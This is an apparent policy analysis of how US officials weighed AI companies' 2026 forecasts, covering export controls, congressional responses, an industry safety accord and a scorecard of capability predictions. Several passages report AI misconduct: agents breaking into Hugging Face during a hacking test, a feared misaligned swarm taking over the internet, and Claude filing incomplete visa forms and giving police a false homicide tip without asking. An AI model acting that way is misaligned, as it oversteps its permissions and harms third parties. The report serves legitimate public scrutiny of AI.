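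On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Anthropic had agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported. Without test results from before and after, outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer or the two sides just settled their dispute.

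### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, which suggests that it was not only punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly on 26 June. It showed officials the model's abilities beforehand, and at their request gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. OpenAI also said that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. The wider launch was approved on 8 July, 12 days after the planned release date.

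Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw this as the answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out. The answer is good but incomplete, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order. That difference could reflect the feud or just the fact that Fable 5 was already in public use. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so its agreement is weak evidence that it thought the delay was justified.

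The episode does show that officials were willing to delay a product from a company they got on well with, which is a bigger step than listening politely to a forecast. But again they acted on a finished model they could examine. They could ask for a 12-day delay without deciding whether Altman was right about AGI by January 2029.

### What the government has not disclosed

An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded by 26 June that the voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agreed in August. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics. If companies know that the government can withdraw a model within hours, they will find it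 hard to refuse a request, even though the order calls participation voluntary.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. It was still secret in October, according to the Center's Adam Conner in Lawfare, a legal publication. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. The hacking test is deliberately classified, which is sensible because publishing it would help attackers and could help developers tune their models to it. That reasoning applies much less to the rules about who decides and how a company can appeal.

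Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much officials believe the companies. A published threshold would at least show what level of ability officials expected soon and considered dangerous. Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing new models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of the few independent testers that had published findings on Mythos.

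## Warnings of superintelligence to Congress and the White House, September to December 2026

In September 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, interviewed Altman in front of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Altman confirmed there that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's next model, Astra, under the voluntary process created by Trump's June order. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability, a level at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

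Altman called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." His "of course" is understandable, because three months earlier a government letter had led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone.

Outsiders learned little from the review because the framework behind it was still secret. ARI (2026) and others urged Trump to publish the framework in a coalition letter of 9 September. Officials could test Astra, but Altman was warning about later models. He said OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that people should take "our word for it".

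This is a much vaguer forecast than his 2025 Senate testimony, with no specific ability, date or probability. He may have been thinking of models already in training, and if so, he knew more than any official did. But he was still asking governments to prepare for something they could not check.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia also warned the ministers against fear-driven messages and said the worst outcome was to be left behind. Axios reported that many of them nodded. Altman wanted a "realistic" approach and objected to both blind optimism and "doomerism" that people use to gain power or control.

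### Anthropic's staff alarm Congress

The most frightening forecasts that autumn came from current and former staff rather than executives, and they reached Congress through social media. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that current employees agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks thought extinction "could happen in the next few years".

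All three wrote "could" without giving a probability, so the posts are compatible with almost any level of confidence. The date also changed as the story spread, from Coxon's "end of the decade", which means about 2030, to "in the next decade" in Solender's opening sentence, which could mean as late as 2036. Either way, the posts imply a forecast about capability, because an AI able to kill everyone would probably have to be far more capable than anything available in 2026.

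Coxon gave up his equity about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which is good evidence that he was sincere and makes his post hard to dismiss as marketing. It is weaker evidence that he was right, since he had been at the company for only four months. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, and it is less clear whether their posts hurt the company or helped it by making its products sound impressively powerful.

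Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Their proposals varied widely in how soon they would take effect:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.
- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. He had introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who said in 2025 that AI would "soon" do its own research.
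- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee to study the subject.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of hurrying. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. That would be soon enough if the danger was still three or four years away, but perhaps not if Marks was right.

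One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility. Most predictions of doom have failed, so this is a sensible first reaction, but an official who relied on it alone would also reject a correct warning. The same lawmaker supported a select committee partly because its members could learn about AI "for me".

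### The chief executives ask for rules

Amodei made a more specific forecast on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July, a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

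Amodei's forecast was that agents would become able to take over the internet between about March and September 2027, if AI kept improving at its recent pace and agents stayed about as badly behaved as the ones in July. He called this "my worry" and gave no probability. Because the forecast is about ability, he can fairly say that agents could have taken over the internet even if none do by September 2027. To check the forecast, an official would need a controlled test of whether a swarm could spread through a large simulated network.

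Amodei said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He now wanted to slow the improvement of models down, in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
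3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to impose it on other frontier companies. Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This wording suggests that he expected models to reach those levels well before 2045.

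ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, called for more government oversight too. But companies disagreed about the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was their strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared they would let the industry regulate itself, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless it says which regulation it wants, because it might prefer a mild federal law to the alternatives.

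Trump replied on 14 September by calling efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Vice-president Vance urged caution, and Johnson mostly deferred to the White House.

Some senators doubted Congress more than they doubted the companies. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed election security and the budget as unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". A legislator could make either remark and still believe everything in Amodei's essay.

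On 23 September Sanders and his allies unveiled their bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Meanwhile, technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. This appeal fits the third step of Amodei's plan, since no single country can slow AI everywhere. It also carried little risk for the executives, because the UN can't regulate American companies unless the American government agrees, and Trump had just called the idea a conspiracy.

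### The White House lunch of 29 September

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch on 29 September, together with Johnson and several cabinet members. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence there. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The other signatories were Musk, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended. Altman, who had spoken to Trump about AGI in January 2025, was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

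Published accounts of the lunch contain no date for AGI or superintelligence from any of these executives. Amodei told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Someone may have given Trump a date in private, as Altman had done before, but nobody has said so.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding" and, when asked why anyone should trust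 technology leaders to regulate themselves, said, "Because they're outstanding people."

Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier. He could now welcome its signature without accepting its predictions, because the accord would be reasonable even if AI stopped improving.

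Trump seemed to accept the companies' optimistic claims and reject their pessimistic ones. He said that day that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would never stifle it. Both kinds of claim depend on AI becoming extremely capable, so he apparently disagreed with Amodei more about danger and policy than about capability. He didn't say what year he expected such AI to arrive either.

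He also made future forecasts harder to interpret. Hours after unveiling America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In federal documents, the term now covers ordinary chatbots like America.gov as well as AI that surpasses the best humans. An official who reads a forecast that super intelligence will transform an agency by 2028 will have to work out which the writer meant.

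### Suspicion of the companies, and a test of sincerity

On the day of the lunch, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require companies to give the board new frontier models at least 45 days before release and to report serious incidents. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, objected. He said he shared the safety concerns, but that the bill gave the board too much power and that federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

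Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, raised the companies' commercial interests most directly. In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he asked whether anyone could trust companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves. Sacks had cited the profit motive in 2025 to dismiss Anthropic's warnings, while Schatz cited it to question the companies' promises. Schatz's argument is stronger, because a company that profits from AI has an obvious reason to break an expensive promise but less direct reasons to exaggerate the danger of its own product.

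Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, came closest to treating the appeals for regulation as a point in the companies' favour. He told Solender that the issue was "so straightforward" because everyone wanted rules, "including the industry". But he was arguing that a law should be easy to pass, not that the companies' support for one made their dates more believable. Axios also mentions a suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic support some regulation because it would burden smaller competitors more. Officials seldom called the warnings marketing outright, though Trump came near it when he talked of fearmongering.

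Senator Josh Hawley, who had examined Anthropic's links with Google in 2023, now wanted compulsory testing of frontier models before release, for national security reasons, and planned a bill on the companies' liability. He had also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attack gave him grounds to act whether or not he believed any forecast, much as Mythos had done for the White House in the spring.

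On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing at which senators heard an estimate from outside the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

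Altman and Pachocki had written in June that AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Their milestone is easier than Kokotajlo's and nine months earlier, so the two forecasts are compatible. Kokotajlo's is much more useful to an official because it gives a probability. It also implies a 50 per cent chance that full automation will take until 2029 or later, which no one would have learned from Hubinger's and Marks's posts.

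Kokotajlo also offered senators a way to tell real caution from "regulatory capture or safetywashing". He said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed slowing down but had not yet meaningfully done so, and that if they did, the trend towards automated AI research at their companies would bend downwards. He suggested cutting the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10 per cent. This is a demanding test, because redirecting most of its research computing would require a company to give up more than publishing an essay does.

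### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Two months later Anthropic proposed limits on its own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that a federal law should include five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. The law would let the government block dangerous models before release and during training or internal use.

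Amodei's speed limit is the clearest indication of his timeline. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. The delay is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI", or full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that AI could not do this yet but might be able to "in the near future". There would be little reason to write a 60-day delay into law if full self-improvement were 20 years away. However, "near future" gives no date, and Amodei could defend the phrase in 2027 or 2032.

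He also described what Anthropic was doing without a law. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It had also paused some product launches.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a paragraph in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. But Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run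 is on hold.

Lifland rated the waiting periods more highly. He estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the fastest period of progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and Lifland's group wants a complete pause in AI research, so it has reason to find smaller steps inadequate. Still, his estimates suggest that a measure can be "substantial" in the burden it places on Anthropic while making little difference to when these milestones arrive.

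The proposed law would also give AI companies less legal protection than some had wanted. In 2025 OpenAI and Google had asked for protection from state laws and from some liability. Amodei now wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and wrote that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but was less impressed by his claim that Anthropic had often sacrificed revenue or its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thought the company sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes didn't, and that at other times circumstances forced its decision.

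Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI also wanted to pace its progress. On the day of the White House lunch, Altman had told CNBC that the company was already doing so, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Rugaber and colleagues report that the day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Stopping a rollout costs a company sales, so this is some evidence of sincerity, but in the quoted remarks Altman gave no date for the models that worried him.

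### Anthropic's stock offering

Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In September, Basu reported, citing Reuters, that the company's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

The offering gives sceptics a much better argument than they had in 2023. Few investors would believe in that path if they expected the company to keep selling slightly better chatbots. Every forecast of powerful AI that Amodei now gives Congress also reaches shareholders, and some of these forecasts support the share price even when he means them as warnings. Officials should therefore be more careful than before about treating his confidence as evidence.

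The offering also gave Anthropic more to lose financially by being cautious. Basu also reported that the prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the training delay is better evidence that Anthropic took these risks seriously. Shareholders could have punished the company for the delay, although Amodei's announcement came too late to reduce the money it had raised.

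Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The reason is plausible, because public shareholders might well have put pressure on those decisions. But the delay did not mean giving up new funding, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

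### Washington's response by early December

Amodei's second essay did not win over conservatives. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine *National Review* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, thought the argument could reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which Democrats would lead.

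The White House kept to the accord but began adding deadlines. Its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This was a modest step towards what Amodei had asked for, though the administration did not endorse his reasons.

Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider these two the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. A legislator could support any of the three bills without accepting the companies' dates, because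 the power to block dangerous models would be useful whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2040.

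## How the forecasts had fared by December 2026

By the time Congress had three bills to compare, the earliest date that Anthropic gave the White House had arrived. No company had shown a single system with all four properties of powerful AI by 5 December 2026. Anthropic's submission allowed for the whole of 2027, and Altman's forecast of AGI runs to January 2029, so neither had been refuted. The firmer version on Anthropic's website, "late 2026 or early 2027", had only a few months left. Clark's spoken forecast to LaHood was the closest to failing, because he had said to expect "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. AI had come much closer to having some of the four properties than others.

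### Nobel-level ability

In mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, AI clearly reached the level Anthropic had in mind. In September 2026 it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

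Hardly anyone outside the companies had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. He himself had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is a success rate of about 9 per cent, which doesn't count against the model, because a human prize winner would fail to solve nearly all of the problems.

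Theoretical physics looks similar, at least for problems that are already well defined. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

But prize winners are also good at deciding which calculations are worth doing, and the evidence that AI can do this is much weaker. The evaluator METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of mathematics problems because a computer can check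 the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

How much this matters depends on what Anthropic's definition means. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads it as covering only work that a Nobel Prize winner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not the discoveries that win prizes. AI had partly met the property. It had passed even the harder standard in mathematics, but Anthropic's definition says "most disciplines", which includes biology and engineering, where progress often depends on slow experiments and the evidence is thinner.

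### Working alone for days

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of how long a task AI can do alone. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of 27 hours has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish in far less time.

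In March 2025, when Anthropic wrote to the White House, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the trend holds, public models will have even odds on tasks of two working weeks, or 80 hours, by about May 2027:

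log₂(80/27) × 3.6 ≈ 5.6 months

Anthropic's definition requires a model to work alone for "hours, days, or even weeks". The forecast for 2027 looks reasonable on this one measure.

Statisticians have found problems with the measure, but none that would overturn the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The growth since March 2025 happened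 above that range, so this criticism hardly applies to it.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. METR's own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program checks the result. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November data on its own researchers, in which agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours for OpenAI's actual work, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

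The gap is wider still for anyone who needs reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. Its ratios imply that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against an extrapolated 26.7 hours. The extrapolated figure probably exaggerates the difference, since Todd thought METR's own 80 per cent measure was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026. But even 6 hours is 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone.

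Anthropic's definition also requires a model to ask for clarification as a good employee would. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to news items collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A good employee would have asked before taking either action. AI had partly acquired this property too. It could work for days on problems with checkable answers, but not dependably, and it could not yet work for weeks.

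### Computers and robots

The visa forms do show that Claude could navigate an ordinary government website. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent during 2025. The median forecaster had expected 60. Anthropic's submission requires only that a system can use the interfaces available to a person doing digital work, and by late 2026 the leading models largely could. Amodei's original essay requires more skill than the most capable humans in the world have, and a score of 72.6 per cent on simple tasks does not meet that much higher standard.

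Control of physical equipment was the least settled of the four properties. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind did better in a real factory in November, when a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. But those models specialise in robots. If powerful AI means one system with all four properties, their results can't be combined with those of OpenAI's separate theorem-proving system to meet the definition.

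### Published verdicts on Anthropic's date

The most careful attempt to make Anthropic's forecast testable was Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt took Anthropic to be predicting a system that could do virtually all AI research, most other scientific research that can be done remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed counting the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027.

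Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic's wording varied so much that he had to guess what probability the company gave it, and he guessed about 50 per cent. He used the firmer "early 2027" version from the website, so his estimate does not cover the rest of 2027, which the submission to the White House also allowed.

He also worked out what would have to happen on the way, since Anthropic had not said. His method was to take *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress by Kokotajlo and others, and squeeze its remaining events into 60 per cent of the time. Some of the resulting milestones have now passed:

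| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would need, according to Greenblatt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week engineering tasks inside an AI company, and usually writes an efficient program for running a large model on new chips | In November, OpenAI's agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks of this second kind |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes engineering tasks of many months | OpenAI reported an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some of a few days |
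| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | People still set priorities and judged results at OpenAI |

The OpenAI entries come from Udinmwen and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). They don't cover Anthropic, which could be further ahead, but the gap between a few days and many months is large. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Greenblatt's squeezed timeline required progress at about 167 per cent of that pace.

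Greenblatt was too cautious about the trend, however. He extrapolated METR's older results to a horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, but public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks by November. His argument that AI would not speed up AI research enough to matter before 2027 also looks doubtful now.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 per cent that AI would speed up progress this much by November. METR's estimate led the project to change its forecast abruptly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably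 arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and gives a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Being able to do all white-collar work is, in most respects, a more demanding standard than Anthropic's four properties.

Officials had reason to be careful with this evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the best support for Anthropic's date still came from inside Anthropic, though an outside group had now seen it. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself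 Yet*.

Todd scored a wider range of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI researchers had expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders were the main group that had expected faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. He thought it would have worked well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to the 22 months between Anthropic's submission and the end of 2026 would put powerful AI anywhere from late 2026 to the autumn of 2030. The rule comes from short forecasts, so it may not work for long ones.

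### Altman's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The part of Altman's 2025 prediction that OpenAI controlled came true. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, eight days after he testified, and in July 2025 it released an agent that could browse websites and make bookings. His claim that agents would be "super assistants" to workers in every industry was much too strong for that year. According to Todd, people used AI in 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was still more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected.

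A study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code, according to an October 2026 Ars Technica report cited by AI Forecast Ledger.

Altman had told senators that AI "may" bring a new wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026. It did, and he deserves some credit for naming the year. But he had said AI would do this by designing experiments on climate, health and national security, and the breakthroughs were mostly in pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. Amodei's forecast was about as close. In July 2023 he told the Senate that AI might produce extraordinary insights across many fields within two to three years. The major mathematical results came two or three months after that period ended, and the breakthroughs covered fewer fields than he had suggested.

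His main forecast, AGI by January 2029, has two years left, but it may already have come true, depending on the definition of AGI. He could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra already meets the loose definition he gave the Senate, which was human-level work in many fields. It clearly falls short of the stricter definition in OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI announces AGI in 2028, senators will need to ask which definition it is using.

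The economic forecasts did worst. Anthropic had told the White House that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. That effect is visible, but it comes from construction and share prices rather than from anything AI can do. It is also far below the 5 per cent over three years that Lehane promised from the first $1 trillion of investment, though that period has not ended.

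### Falling prices

OpenAI's claim that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year has held up best of all. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A price takes almost as long to fall by 90 per cent at Epoch AI's rate (just under 11 months) as at OpenAI's (12 months), but over three years it would fall about 2,200-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

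Individual examples vary a great deal, as they did when Lehane cited GPT-4o. Epoch AI found that, in under 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a doctorate-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Averages over many tests are a much better guide, and OpenAI's average, if anything, slightly understated how fast costs fell.

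OpenAI's claim about benchmarks also did well. Lehane had written that computers now beat humans at a new test within one to two years. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2 per cent at the end of 2024, 41 per cent a year later and 94 per cent by September 2026. These claims all describe how fast AI was improving or getting cheaper, and they could be true even if AGI were much further away than Altman thought.

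### The biological forecast

Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons is harder to judge. He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026), AI would supply all the missing knowledge for an attack unless developers added safeguards.

Anthropic acted on this slightly early. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but its tests could not rule this out as they had for earlier models. The decision fits the forecast's timing well, and it imposed enough of a burden on Anthropic to suggest that the company believed the forecast. But Anthropic made the forecast, wrote the threshold and ran most of the tests,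 so its decision does not independently confirm the forecast.

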